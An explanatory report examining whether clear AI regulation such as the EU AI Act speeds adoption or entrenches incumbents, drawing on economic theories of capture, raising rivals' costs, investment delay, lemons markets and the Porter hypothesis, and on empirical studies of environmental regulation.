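# Clear AI Regulation, Adoption and Incumbents: What Past Evidence Shows

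## The question and the terms used to answer it

AI regulation consists of the laws, standards and official guidance that govern how firms build, sell and use artificial intelligence (AI). The European Union (EU) passed the first comprehensive AI law, the AI Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021, the EU published the final text in July 2024, and lawmakers amended it in 2026, according to the European Parliament's official timeline, *AI Act* (2025). In the United States, several states have their own AI laws, and in late 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against those that the administration considers burdensome.

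People disagree about how such laws affect the spread of AI. Supporters say that clear rules lead to earlier investment and use, because a developer that knows what the law will require can build a product once and sell it widely, and a hospital or bank that trusts the rules will buy sooner. The European Commission writes in *AI Act*, its public guide to the law, that the Act and the support programmes around it "strengthen uptake, investment and innovation". This claim is hard to test because it covers the programmes as well as the law. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI policy, reports that the government made the case from the buyers' side in its AI Opportunities Action Plan, arguing that good regulatory processes would raise business confidence and public assurance.

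Critics answer that rules mainly add costs, and that large firms bear those costs more easily. Their argument depends on fixed compliance costs, meaning costs of obeying a rule that do not grow with sales, such as a lawyer's opinion or a safety certificate. Variable compliance costs grow with sales, users or data. High fixed costs may protect incumbents, the firms already established in a market, and lead to entrenchment, a lasting gain in incumbents' position because rivals leave, shrink or never enter. Noah (2026) raises a political version of this worry in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, which favours regulation but warns against leaving its design to Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers.

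### Buyers and sellers

Both claims can be true of the same rule, because one is largely about buyers and the other about sellers. Suppose four firms sell hospitals AI software that reads X-rays, in a market worth €100 million a year (all figures are invented). Two firms sell €40 million each and two sell €10 million each. All four keep 15 percent of sales as profit. The government then requires a safety certificate that costs every seller €2 million a year.

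Hospitals that had distrusted the software start to buy it, so adoption rises by a fifth and the market grows to €120 million. Each small firm's sales rise to €12 million, which brings in €1.8 million in profit before paying for the certificate. That is less than the certificate costs, so both small firms leave, halving the number of sellers. The two large firms divide the market and earn €7 million each after paying for their certificates, up from €6 million.

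The result depends on the type and size of the cost. If the government had charged a levy of 2 percent of sales instead, a small firm would have paid €240,000 out of its €1.8 million and stayed in business. A certificate priced at €1 million would also have left four sellers, though the small ones would have earned less than before. With only two sellers left, prices may later rise, and hospitals may end up buying less than they would have from four. A researcher who stopped after one year would then record the gain in adoption but miss the later loss.

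The claims do conflict over total investment. A clear rule may increase investment in large developers and reduce it in start-ups, and neither argument alone is enough to establish which change is larger.

### Clarity and stringency

It helps to separate two properties of regulation that much of the public argument treats as a single quantity. Regulatory clarity is how well a firm can predict what a rule requires of it, when, and how officials will enforce it. Stringency is how much the rule requires, however clearly it is written. Regulatory uncertainty is the lack of clarity. In *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, Vinals Musquera and Brennen (2026), two researchers at New York University, find the evidence on regulation as such mixed, and the evidence that uncertainty discourages investment much more consistent. They also accept the critics' point that fixed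 costs tend to weigh more on small firms.

Each combination of the two properties is possible.

| | Light demands | Heavy demands |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Tell customers that they are dealing with a chatbot | Keep a car's exhaust below a set limit for each pollutant |
| Unclear | Use AI "responsibly", with no guidance and a token fine (an invented rule) | Prepare hiring software for the AI Act while most of the technical standards are missing |

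The duty to disclose chatbots comes from the AI Act. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks would still have to disclose chatbots to customers from August 2026, even though lawmakers were postponing heavier duties. The European Commission has also published guidelines on the Act's transparency duties, according to the law firm COBALT. A bank can work out what the duty requires and comply at little cost.

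Vehicle limits may cost a manufacturer billions in engineering, but an engineer can measure whether a car meets them. The economist Garrett Johnson contrasts these limits with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, in *Economic research on privacy regulation* (2023), a review of research on the GDPR. Johnson compares GDPR compliance to a "cookbook" with many options, whereas other rules offer a single "checklist".

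Hiring software belongs in the bottom right-hand cell because it is a high-risk system, meaning an AI system whose use the AI Act lists as sensitive and subjects to its heaviest product duties. A developer that follows the official technical standards is legally presumed to comply. However, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 the European Parliament could list only one published standard. Developers therefore know roughly what the law requires but have little official detail on how to show that they comply.

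The cells of the table are not always easy to tell apart, partly because enforcement varies. Johnson notes that before the GDPR, officials seldom enforced some of Europe's privacy laws, so ignoring them was a workable strategy. Such a law can be heavy as written but place almost no burden on firms in practice. It may even be clear, in a sense, if every firm expects officials not to enforce it.

Unclear rules also cost more to obey, because firms pay for legal advice, prepare for several readings of the same article, and sometimes redo the work. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, acknowledges that late standards and late national arrangements made the burden heavier than expected. A government can therefore lower the cost of a rule by explaining it, without relaxing it.

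A clear rule can still change over time. The OECD policy note *Promoting Technological Innovation to Address Climate Change* lists four things investors may be unsure of: a policy's future stringency, timing, nature and duration. The OECD argues that governments can adjust a policy without adding to this uncertainty if they do so predictably. Its measurements cover public research spending, which is a subsidy and so only roughly comparable to a rule. At a given level of support, volatile spending removed between half and two-thirds of the benefit to environmental invention.

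Flexibility can conflict with clarity. The OECD's analysts found more innovation where a policy set the goal and let firms choose the means. But the GDPR gives firms a wide choice of means, and this leaves parts of compliance open to judgement. A regulator who wants both flexibility and clarity has to state the goal in terms that somebody can check, as exhaust limits do. This is much harder for fairness in hiring.

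### What researchers measure

"Innovation" and "competition" are too broad to measure directly, so researchers count something narrower. Six outcomes recur in the literature on regulation:

- Investment: the money that firms or their backers commit to making or installing a technology. Many researchers count venture capital deals, in which investors buy stakes in young firms.
- Entry: the arrival of new firms or products in a market. Researchers often count exits alongside it.
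- Adoption: the use of a technology by firms or people, as distinct from investment in making it. The figures usually come from surveys.
- Concentration: how far a few firms hold a market.
- Profits: what remains of sales after costs, usually from company accounts.
- Patents: legal rights over inventions, which researchers use as a rough count of new technology.

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. In an example from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, a market of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent scores 2,600. The index runs from close to zero, for a market of many small firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. American competition authorities generally call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

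In the hospital example, these outcomes move in different directions. Adoption rises by 20 percent while the index rises from 3,400 to 5,000. Total profit falls from €15 million to €14 million, but average profit per firm nearly doubles, from €3.75 million to €7 million, because the average no longer includes the two weakest firms. A researcher with accounts only for firms still trading would see the rise in average profit and might conclude that the rule had been good for business. Vinals Musquera and Brennen warn about this bias in research on start-ups, where researchers can observe only the firms that survive.

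Findings from actual studies also differ. In Johnson's review, Jia and colleagues find that the number of EU venture deals fell by 26 percent after officials began to enforce the GDPR, while Chen and colleagues find 30 percent more patenting among IT service firms, with a wide margin of error. These results could both be true, because venture deals reflect what investors expect, patents may come from research that an established firm paid for years earlier, and the two counts cover different firms.

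Each measure also has defects. Research spending can rise because a firm is paying for compliance, as Vinals Musquera and Brennen point out. Industries differ in how readily they patent. Firms over-report or under-report innovation in surveys, and many do not reply. A fall in venture deals therefore does not by itself show that adoption fell.

### Difference-in-differences

Most of the studies that estimate the size of a rule's effect use some form of difference-in-differences, which Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call arguably the most popular quasi-experimental design. In a quasi-experimental study, researchers do not assign the rule at random, as they would in a trial, but draw their comparison from events as they happened.

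Say that a new law takes effect in one region and not in another. Funding for start-ups in the region with the law falls from 100 to 80. In the other region it falls from 100 to 95, perhaps because interest rates rose everywhere. The estimated effect of the law is the difference between the two changes:

(80 − 100) − (95 − 100) = −20 − (−5) = −15

A simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed the whole fall of 20 to the law. The method assumes that without the law both groups would have changed by the same amount, so funding in the regulated region would also have fallen to 95. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. It does not require the groups to start at the same level.

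Nobody can observe what would have happened without the law, so researchers check whether the two groups moved together in earlier years. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022) point out in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* that such tests often lack the statistical power to detect a real divergence. Even if the groups had moved together exactly, that would not rule out a separate shock, such as a banking crisis, that struck one region just after the law began.

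Roth and colleagues stress a further assumption, often left unstated, that the law has no effect before it starts. Legislators tend to announce laws well in advance. The EU passed the GDPR in April 2016 and made it enforceable on 25 May 2018, which gave investors two years to react. Suppose some investors in the invented region had already withdrawn by the "before" reading, and funding would otherwise have been 110 rather than 100. The true effect is then (80 − 110) − (95 − 100), a fall of 25, but the standard calculation still gives a fall of 15.

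The law can also affect the comparison group, which can bias the estimate in either direction. If investors moved 3 units of funding from the regulated region to the other one, the second region would have fallen to 92 without them, and the true effect is a fall of 12. If the law also bound foreign firms with customers in the regulated region, and caused 3 of the 5 points lost elsewhere, the true effect is a fall of 18. Johnson regards the lack of an unaffected comparison group as an unusually serious problem for research on the GDPR, which covers most of Europe and many firms outside it.

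The calculation cannot separate the effect of a law's clarity from the effect of its stringency, because it gives a single figure for everything that changed when the law began. If a law brought new duties, larger fines and vague wording on the same day, the figure of 15 covers their combined effect, and researchers cannot tell from it how much of the fall a clearer text would have prevented. To learn that, they need cases in which only clarity or only stringency changed, which are scarce. One example is an agency explaining an existing duty without changing it.

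### Why older rules come into it

The record on AI rules is still short. The EU's bans on certain AI practices have applied only since February 2025, and the duties for high-risk systems will not start until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. So far, researchers can study only how firms behave as they anticipate the high-risk duties. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026), a paper on how regulators learn under the AI Act, cites several studies and surveys that link uncertainty about the law to hesitant investment, but these tell us little about what will happen once officials enforce it. Researchers have years of data on environmental, medical, financial and privacy rules, including data on firms that closed, but these rules are imperfect guides to AI regulation. Vinals Musquera and Brennen caution against generalising from the GDPR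 to all technology regulation, and an exhaust limit has little in common with a duty to document training data. The GDPR comes closest, since it already binds AI developers that use personal data. Evidence from older rules can show whether a mechanism, such as fixed costs driving out small firms, operates at all and roughly how strongly, but only the newer and thinner evidence on AI rules can confirm whether it operates in AI.

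## Theories from 1970 to 1995: protection, delay, trust and innovation

Most arguments about AI rules draw on mechanisms that economists described between 1970 and 1995 in work on trucks, oil, used cars and pollution. A rule can protect established firms from rivals. It can delay investment while firms wait to learn its terms. It can also give buyers a reason to trust sellers they cannot judge for themselves, or push firms to find better ways of working. Each effect depends on conditions that the economists mostly spelled out.

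### Protection

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. Many economists had assumed that governments regulate to protect the public. Stigler and Claire Friedland had earlier studied electricity regulation and found no evidence that it had lowered prices for consumers, according to ProMarket (2022), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center.

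An industry can profit from the government's power to compel people, which private firms lack. Stigler lists four things that industries ask for: cash, limits on new entrants, measures against substitute products, and price-fixing. Limits on entry are often worth more than cash, because a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it. On this view, that is why American oil refiners preferred import quotas to a subsidy. The quotas cost consumers about $5 billion a year, though $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the refiners.

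The evidence in the article is suggestive but uneven. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had admitted no new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. The number of federally licensed road carriers fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to about 16,000 in 1959, while truck freight grew enormously. Stigler also compared the weight limits that 48 states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railroads were fighting the new competition. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, where rail journeys were longer (so trucks took less of the railroads' business) and where the roads were better. For four-wheeled trucks, these three factors explained half the variation between states. But a government that cared only about its roads would also allow heavier trucks on better ones, so the result for road quality does not favour the theory. A test on eleven licensed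 occupations was weaker still, since more than half the estimated effects were statistically insignificant.

Voters put up with such rules because each loses too little to justify the trouble of opposing them, while the industry has a great deal at stake. The theory therefore applies only when an industry's members can organise, its opponents cannot, and officials can enforce the rules against newcomers. Stigler gives domestic service as a trade where controlling entry would be nearly impossible.

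Small firms do not always lose from regulation, because political bargaining gives them more influence than their sales would. Under the oil import quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 percent of the oil they used each day, while the largest could import only 3.8 percent. The theory predicts that rules will favour firms already in an industry over those outside it, but not necessarily large firms over small ones.

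Writers now call this regulatory capture, meaning that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the phrase does not appear in the 1971 article. According to ProMarket, critics object that the article treats industry influence as all or nothing and the state as a single body, and that political scientists had described the same pattern years earlier. Accusations of capture have since become common in disputes over AI rules.

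#### Raising rivals' costs

A firm can also gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its rivals more. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explain how this works in a market with one dominant firm and many small ones. Raising rivals' costs can bring the dominant firm an immediate profit, even if no rival closes, because the rivals produce less and the price rises. Cutting prices to ruin them, by contrast, loses money at once, and the firm may never recover it. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard, which may shut out rivals and cost the dominant firm almost nothing.

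The dominant firm profits if the price rises by more than its own average cost. If it keeps its output unchanged, the price rise is approximately:

ΔMC ÷ [1 + ε ÷ ((1 − σ) × εₛ)]

Here ΔMC is the increase in the rivals' marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit), and σ is the dominant firm's market share. The elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 percent, and εₛ is the percentage by which the small firms increase their supply in response to the same rise.

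Suppose that the dominant firm has 60 percent of the market, that ε is 0.5 and εₛ is 2, and that a rule adds €10 to the rivals' marginal cost. The price rises by about €6.15, so the dominant firm gains if the rule raises its own average cost by less than that. If ε were 5, meaning buyers could easily do without the product, the price would rise by only about €1.40. The strategy therefore works best on products that buyers find hard to give up.

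The formula covers variable costs. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory focused on these costs. A fixed compliance cost does not change marginal cost, so it gives a small firm no reason to cut output, but it can still make the firm close or deter a new one from starting.

A fixed compliance cost of €200,000 is 10 percent of revenue for a firm that sells €2 million a year and 0.01 percent for a firm that sells €2 billion. If both have a profit margin of 8 percent before the cost, the small firm's €160,000 profit becomes a €40,000 loss, while the large firm's €160 million profit falls by an eighth of one percent. In effect, the rule sets a minimum level of sales for a firm to break even, equal to the fixed cost divided by the profit margin. That minimum is €2.5 million at a margin of 8 percent and €1 million at 20 percent.

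The comparison overstates the gap if the large firm has more products to certify. Certifying fifty products at €200,000 each would cost it €10 million, or 0.5 percent of revenue, which is still a twentieth of the small firm's burden. But a lower percentage doesn't in itself benefit the large firm, which also has to pay for certification. It gains overall only if a rival shrinks, leaves the market or never enters it, as in the hospital example.

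### Delay

Firms may also delay investing because they do not yet know what a rule will require. Ben Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1983) uses the value of waiting to explain why investment swings so sharply over the business cycle. The argument holds only if a firm cannot get its money back once it has invested and will learn something useful by waiting.

An earlier version, Bernanke (1980), states the resulting rule. A firm should invest now only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that the investment turns out to be a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of the mistake.

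A firm can build a project for 100. Next year the government will adopt either a lenient rule, which would make the project worth 160, or a strict one, which would make it worth 60. The two are equally likely, and the firm discounts money received a year later by 10 percent. If the firm builds today, it also earns 10 in the year before the rule arrives, which offsets the discounting. The project is therefore worth 110 today on average, so building now gains the firm 10 on average.

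A firm that waits can see the rule first and build only if it is lenient. It has an equal chance of gaining 60 or nothing, which averages 30 next year, or 27.3 in today's money. Waiting is therefore worth 17.3 more than building today, even though building today is profitable on average.

Bernanke's rule gives the same answer. Delay costs the firm 10 in lost earnings but saves 9.1 by postponing a payment of 100, so the net cost is 0.9. Delay also lets the firm avoid a 50 percent chance of losing 40 next year, an expected loss of 18.2 in today's money. The difference is 17.3.

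The gain from waiting depends only on the bad outcome. If the lenient rule made the project worth 260 instead of 160, the firm would still gain 17.3 by waiting. Building today would become the better choice only if the project were worth at least 98 under the strict rule. A government that wants firms to stop waiting therefore achieves more by ruling out the harshest version of a law than by hinting at a generous one.

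Now suppose the government commits today to a middling rule, under which the project is certain to be worth 110. The firm builds at once and gains 10, since waiting a year would reduce the gain to 9.1. If the government instead commits to the strict rule, which is equally clear, the firm never builds.

Clarity alone does less than supporters of clear rules sometimes suggest. If the government announced today the rule it would have adopted next year, the firm would build in the same half of cases, only a year sooner. The middling rule brings investment in every case because it also removes the possibility of a strict one. The firm may still prefer uncertainty, since it gains 27.3 on average from waiting and 10 from the certain middling rule. Firms that ask for certainty may well want a guarantee that the rule will be lenient.

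Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, works through a similar case and shows when waiting is not the better choice. A factory costs $800 and makes one product a year, which sells for $100 now and for either $150 or $50 from next year. Building today gains $300 and waiting a year gains $386. If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build today, because the lost revenue would outweigh the benefit of waiting. Firms therefore go ahead with very profitable projects despite the uncertainty. They also go ahead with projects that a rival might take first, or that depend on a patent or lease about to expire. Pindyck concludes that stability and credibility may do more for investment than tax incentives or interest rates. Dixit and Pindyck (1995), in *The new option view of investment*, briefly introduced the theory they had set out at length in a book the year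 before.

Uncertainty must also be temporary to delay investment. Bernanke notes that it has no effect on the decision if nothing is likely to reduce it soon, since the firm would learn nothing by waiting. A vague law that officials never intend to explain may make a project less attractive, but firms have a reason to postpone the project only if they expect guidance, for example because officials have promised it for next year. Stokey (2013), in *Wait-and-See*, models a possible one-time tax change and finds that firms stop investing until the uncertainty ends, then carry out the postponed projects together. A researcher who measured investment only during the waiting period would mistake postponed investment for lost investment.

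Theory does not settle whether uncertainty reduces investment. A firm that can easily adjust its output may profit from volatile prices, because it expands when they are high and contracts when they are low. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* surveys these arguments and tests them on American manufacturers. It finds a negative effect, consistent with the theory of irreversible investment, and no sign of a positive one. The tests concern uncertainty in general, not uncertainty about rules.

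### Trust

The theories so far explain who bears the burden of a rule and when, but a rule can also solve a problem. In *The Market for "Lemons"* (a "lemon" is a bad car), Akerlof (1970) explained how a market can fail because buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones. Sellers of used cars know the quality of what they are selling, but buyers know only the average quality. Buyers therefore offer an average price, which the owners of good cars refuse. The average quality of the cars still for sale then falls, and buyers offer less.

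In the article's example, the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car should be sold. At a price of 1, however, only owners of cars worth 1 or less will sell. The average quality on sale is 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody buys. No cars are sold at a lower price either, because at any price the average car on offer is worth only three quarters of that price to a buyer.

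A minimum quality standard can revive the market. The table extends Akerlof's example, assuming that the government can measure quality and keep every car below the minimum off the market, and that buyers have enough money.

| Minimum quality | Share of all cars sold | Average gain per car, sold or not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 |
| 0.67 | 67% | 0.44 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.38 |
| 1.8 | 10% | 0.10 |
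| None, but buyers can judge every car | 100% | 0.50 |

A modest standard recovers most of the gain the market lost, but a very high one removes most of the cars and recovers little. Owners whose cars pass would still like the very high standard, because they could charge up to 2.85 a car, compared with 2 under the standard of 0.67.

Hayne Leland analysed such standards in 1979 and reached similar conclusions. Minimum standards can raise welfare in some markets, though they are generally not the ideal solution, and an industry that sets its own standard is likely to set it too high. The same standard can therefore reassure buyers and protect existing firms by excluding competitors, and which effect is larger depends on how high the standard is. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, Leland found standards more useful where quality costs little to provide, and accepted that certification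 would probably do better than licensing. Certification tells buyers which sellers meet a standard and leaves the others free to trade, which is closer to the last row of the table.

A later working paper by Metzger for the US Federal Trade Commission narrowed the case further. It confirmed that such markets tend to have a lemons problem and that a minimum standard may or may not help, but rejected Leland's claim that licensing is always desirable where suppliers' opportunity costs (what they could earn elsewhere) are decreasing.

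According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2018), the economist Jonathan Berk and a co-author go further. They argue that prices already fall to reflect the presence of charlatans, so a standard that removes the charlatans reduces competition and leaves consumers paying more. In their model, even public information about quality makes consumers worse off. The disagreement depends largely on what good sellers do when the price falls. In the 1970 article, the market collapses because the owner of a good car can keep driving it instead of selling. If good sellers have no better option, they stay in the market, and the lower price compensates buyers for the risk.

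Private firms can also supply trust, for instance through their reputations. Akerlof warned that such institutions tend to be large and may lead to concentrations of power. A public standard might therefore help an unknown seller of a good product, although rules are usually expected to favour large firms. This would require that buyers trust the certificate and that a small firm can afford it.

### Innovation

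Michael Porter, a professor at Harvard Business School, made the more ambitious claim in 1991 that strict environmental rules often improve firms' position against foreign competitors. In 1995, Porter and Claas van der Linde used case studies to develop the claim, arguing that pollution is often a waste of materials, so a firm that has to cut pollution may also find ways to cut its costs. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2010) traces the claim and the dispute that followed.

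Porter and van der Linde gave five reasons why a well-designed rule could have this effect:

- It signals to companies where they are probably wasting resources.
- A duty to gather information makes managers more aware of the problem.
- It reduces uncertainty about whether environmental investments will pay.
- It puts pressure on firms to innovate.
- It keeps competition fair during the change, when some firms might otherwise gain by putting off the expense.

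The third reason concerns clarity and agrees with Bernanke's argument, since a firm that doubts a cleaner process will be rewarded has reason to wait. The other reasons depend mainly on stringency, because a rule that requires no change puts no pressure on firms. The claim also depends on how regulation is designed. Porter favoured instruments that let firms choose their methods, such as taxes and tradable pollution permits, over rules that prescribe a technology.

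Palmer, Oates and Portney replied in 1995 that a firm seeking profit would already have taken any step that pays for itself, so a law either changes nothing or costs the firm money. If a cleaner process costs €100,000 and saves €120,000 in materials, a competent firm adopts it without a law. If it saves only €60,000, a law requiring it leaves the firm €40,000 worse off.

Porter answered that firms do not always make the best choices, because managers have limited time and incomplete information and may never have measured the waste. Porter and van der Linde also conceded that the savings from innovation will sometimes be less than the cost of complying with a rule, particularly before firms have learned to innovate cheaply.

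The critics assume that firms find every saving, which anyone who has worked in a large organisation may doubt. But even if firms miss savings, it does not follow that a regulator can find them. A rule that forces managers to look for waste will sometimes reveal some and sometimes only use up their time. Ambec and colleagues describe later models that show when regulation could raise profits. In one, managers put off worthwhile investments because the cost comes now and the benefit later, and a legal duty overcomes the delay. In another, each firm spends too little on research because its competitors copy the results, and a rule that binds them all leaves them all better off. These models show that regulation can raise profits in theory, but not how often it does so in practice. Researchers have tested that mainly on environmental rules.

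### What the theories predict for firms and buyers

Apart from Stigler and from Salop and Scheffman, the original authors say little about firm size, so several entries in this table are inferences from their arguments.

| Theory | Small firms | Large firms | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | New ones stay out and weak ones close, unless they win exemptions | Gain if the rule costs their rivals more than it costs them | Pay more and have fewer sellers to choose from |
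| Delay | Postpone projects, and may run out of money first | Postpone projects and resume them later | Get new products later |
| Trust | Good but unknown firms win customers, and those below the standard leave | Sell more, but lose some of the advantage of a famous name | Buy more, and lose the cheapest products |
| Innovation | Gain if they can find savings or sell new methods | Gain if the savings exceed the cost of compliance | Get better or cheaper products where firms innovate |

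The delay entry for small firms reflects their difficulty in financing a wait. In Bernanke's model, a firm that waits loses output or pays more to build later. A start-up must also pay its staff while it waits, so a year of uncertainty may put it out of business, while a large firm can work on something else. But large firms may have more projects to postpone, so their delays could account for more of the total fall in investment.

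Some observations would help distinguish the theories. If investment falls before a rule is final and recovers soon afterwards, the cause is probably delay, whereas protection predicts that firms kept out of the market will stay out. A rise in sales after a standard takes effect points to trust, especially if unknown sellers share in it. If sales fall and prices rise, protection is more plausible, although an expensive standard that no incumbent asked for would have the same result. Market effects therefore cannot establish the motive behind a rule, and a researcher who suspects capture also needs evidence of who lobbied for what.

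The theories also differ in whether they mainly concern a rule's clarity or its stringency. Delay is mainly about clarity, because firms wait for information, although whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how harsh the worst possible rule would be. Fixed costs, minimum standards and Porter's pressure to innovate are mainly about stringency. A government could therefore publish clear guidance that leads firms to start projects they had postponed, and still drive out small firms with the cost of a required certificate.

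## Tests on environmental rules, 1997 to 2018

Economists first tested Porter's claim on the environmental rules he had in mind, mostly with data on manufacturers in North America and Europe. They found fairly consistently that stricter rules lead firms to do more research and invent more in the area a rule covers. The evidence that firms end up more profitable is much weaker, and few researchers have studied firms a rule kept out of a market.

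### Three versions of the Porter hypothesis

Part of the early dispute arose because people used the same name for different claims. Jaffe and Palmer (1997), in *Environmental Regulation and Innovation*, separated three:

- The weak version: regulation leads firms to innovate in some areas, mainly to comply more cheaply.
- The narrow version: certain types of regulation stimulate innovation, namely those that set a goal and leave the method to firms.
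- The strong version: firms overlook profitable opportunities, and the shock of a new rule leads them to find products or processes that comply with it and also raise profits.

Suppose a government limits the fumes from paint, and a manufacturer spends €1 million developing a cleaner paint. This supports the weak version whether or not the new paint makes money. If the paint brings in €1.2 million in extra profit, the strong version holds as well. If it brings in only €400,000, the rule has led to an invention but cost the firm €600,000. Much of the confusion in public debate comes from people citing evidence for the weak version as if it supported the strong one.

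### Research spending and patents

Jaffe and Palmer studied 24 groups of American manufacturing industries between 1975 and 1991. They measured stringency by what firms had spent on pollution-control equipment, as reported to the Census Bureau. In simplified form, their main estimate is:

log(research spending) = 0.15 × log(compliance spending the year before) + the effects of the industry's size, government research funding, the year and the industry itself

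The figure of 0.15 means that when an industry's compliance spending rose by 10 percent, its research spending rose by about 1.5 percent soon afterwards. If compliance spending doubled, research spending rose by about 11 percent. Jaffe and Palmer call the effect small, but it remained after several changes to the calculation.

The estimate turns negative if the equation leaves out its last term, the effect of the industry itself, because high-tech industries do a lot of research and spend relatively little on pollution control, while heavy industries do the reverse. Including the term compares each industry with itself over time, which tests whether an industry does more research after its own compliance costs rise. Even then, the response varied. A third of the industries showed a clear increase on both of the measures that Jaffe and Palmer tried, while makers of fabricated metal products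 showed a clear fall.

They found no detectable effect on the number of patents. This may be partly due to the data. The American patent office sorts patents by technology, not by the filing firm's industry, so an electronic fuel controller invented by a car maker would count towards electronics. A total count also includes many inventions unrelated to pollution. Researchers who counted only environmental patents did find an increase. Lanjouw and Mody had already found one in 1993, with a lag of one to two years, and Ambec and colleagues list several later studies with the same result.

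Jaffe and Palmer cautioned that compliance spending is an imperfect measure of how strict a rule is. A firm may spend a lot because its plant is old or its response clumsy, and a rule harsh enough to close plants could lower the recorded spending. They also could not tell whether firms did the extra research because they had noticed new opportunities, as the strong version holds, or whether it took money from better projects.

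### The European carbon market

Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016), in *Environmental policy and directed technological change*, used a better comparison. In 2005 the EU launched its Emissions Trading System, which requires power stations and large factories to hold tradable permits for the carbon dioxide they emit. The system covers only plants above a certain size, such as glassworks that can melt more than 20 tonnes a day. Two similar firms can therefore face different rules because one runs a single large plant and the other runs several small ones.

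The carbon market's estimated effect on patenting depends on the comparison group. Covered firms filed 972 patents for low-carbon technology in the five years before the market's launch and 2,189 in the five years after. Patents by all other firms rose by 65 percent over the same period. If covered firms had followed that trend, they would have filed about 1,604, so the carbon market would appear to have added 585 patents.

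But the covered firms were unusual from the start, making up about one in 5,500 firms while filing about one in twelve low-carbon patents. Calel and Dechezleprêtre matched 3,428 covered firms with 4,373 uncovered ones in the same country and industry, with similar sales, age and patent records. On this comparison, the carbon market added 84 patents, an increase of 36 percent (margin of error 20 to 69 percent). Extending the estimate to all 5,568 covered firms gives 183 extra patents, an increase of 9 percent and less than a third of the simple figure.

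Covered firms did not cut back on other inventions to produce the low-carbon ones, so the policy did not merely move research from one field to another. But the effect on Europe as a whole was tiny, because the extra patents made up less than 1 percent of all low-carbon patents filed at the European Patent Office and account for about 2 percent of the surge in such patents after 2005. Calel and Dechezleprêtre also examined 12,000 firms that probably sold technology to the covered firms or bought it from them, and found no compelling evidence that they responded.

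The main weakness of any matching study is that firms that look alike may differ in ways the researchers cannot see. Calel and Dechezleprêtre did not match firms on number of employees, but the matched groups were similar in this respect too, which is some reassurance. The result also depends on relatively few inventions, since the 3,428 covered firms together filed only 316 low-carbon patents in five years.

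Calel (2020), in *Adopt or Innovate*, followed up with a study of about 900 British firms that separated innovation from adoption, two responses people often confuse. Covered firms raised their low-carbon patenting and research spending by roughly 20 to 30 percent, but did not substantially adopt existing low-carbon technology. Calel describes the estimates as suggestive, because few firms patent and some versions of the calculation give much smaller effects.

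American power companies had done the opposite when the United States introduced tradable permits for sulphur dioxide in 1995. They installed equipment already on the market and bought cleaner coal, and patents for sulphur controls fell. Calel's explanation is that earlier American rules had given firms mature equipment to choose from, whereas carbon dioxide was a newer concern. If so, a rule's effects on invention and adoption depend on what firms can already buy. It would also mean that patent counts are a poor guide to whether anyone is using the technology, whether after a carbon market or the GDPR.

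### Profits and productivity

A 2011 study by Paul Lanoie and co-authors was the first to test the whole chain from regulation through innovation to business results. It used an OECD survey of more than 4,000 companies in seven industrialised countries. Ambec and colleagues, who include Lanoie, describe its method and results.

The researchers first estimated how much environmental innovation increased when companies perceived the rules as more severe. They then estimated how the innovation predicted by this first step affected business performance. Both effects were positive, as Porter would expect. But regulation also reduced performance directly, and the gain from innovation offset only part of that loss. The results therefore supported the weak version of Porter's hypothesis but not the strong version.

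This study measures how severe companies perceived the rules to be. Managers of struggling firms may be more likely to call the rules harsh, which would make regulation look worse for business than it is.

Ambec and colleagues also object that most research of this kind gives firms no time to innovate. Lanoie and other co-authors had allowed for this in a 2008 study of 17 manufacturing industries in Quebec. Stricter rules lowered productivity in the first year and raised it slightly in the second. By the third and fourth years, modest gains had more than made up for the initial loss.

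*The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018) is a meta-analysis of studies on how environmental regulation affects productivity or competitiveness. It combines more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications. The estimates varied widely in sign and significance, and the most likely result was statistically insignificant. This means researchers usually could not tell the effect from zero, but there may still have been an effect, since a noisy study can miss a real gain or loss.

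Positive results were more likely in studies of states, regions or countries than in studies of plants, firms or industries, although insignificant results were the most common at both levels. Cohen and Tubb consider this consistent with the strong version, because Porter had argued that strict but flexible rules would improve a country's position over time. Their reading is generous, because most estimates cannot be distinguished from zero and the pattern has other explanations.

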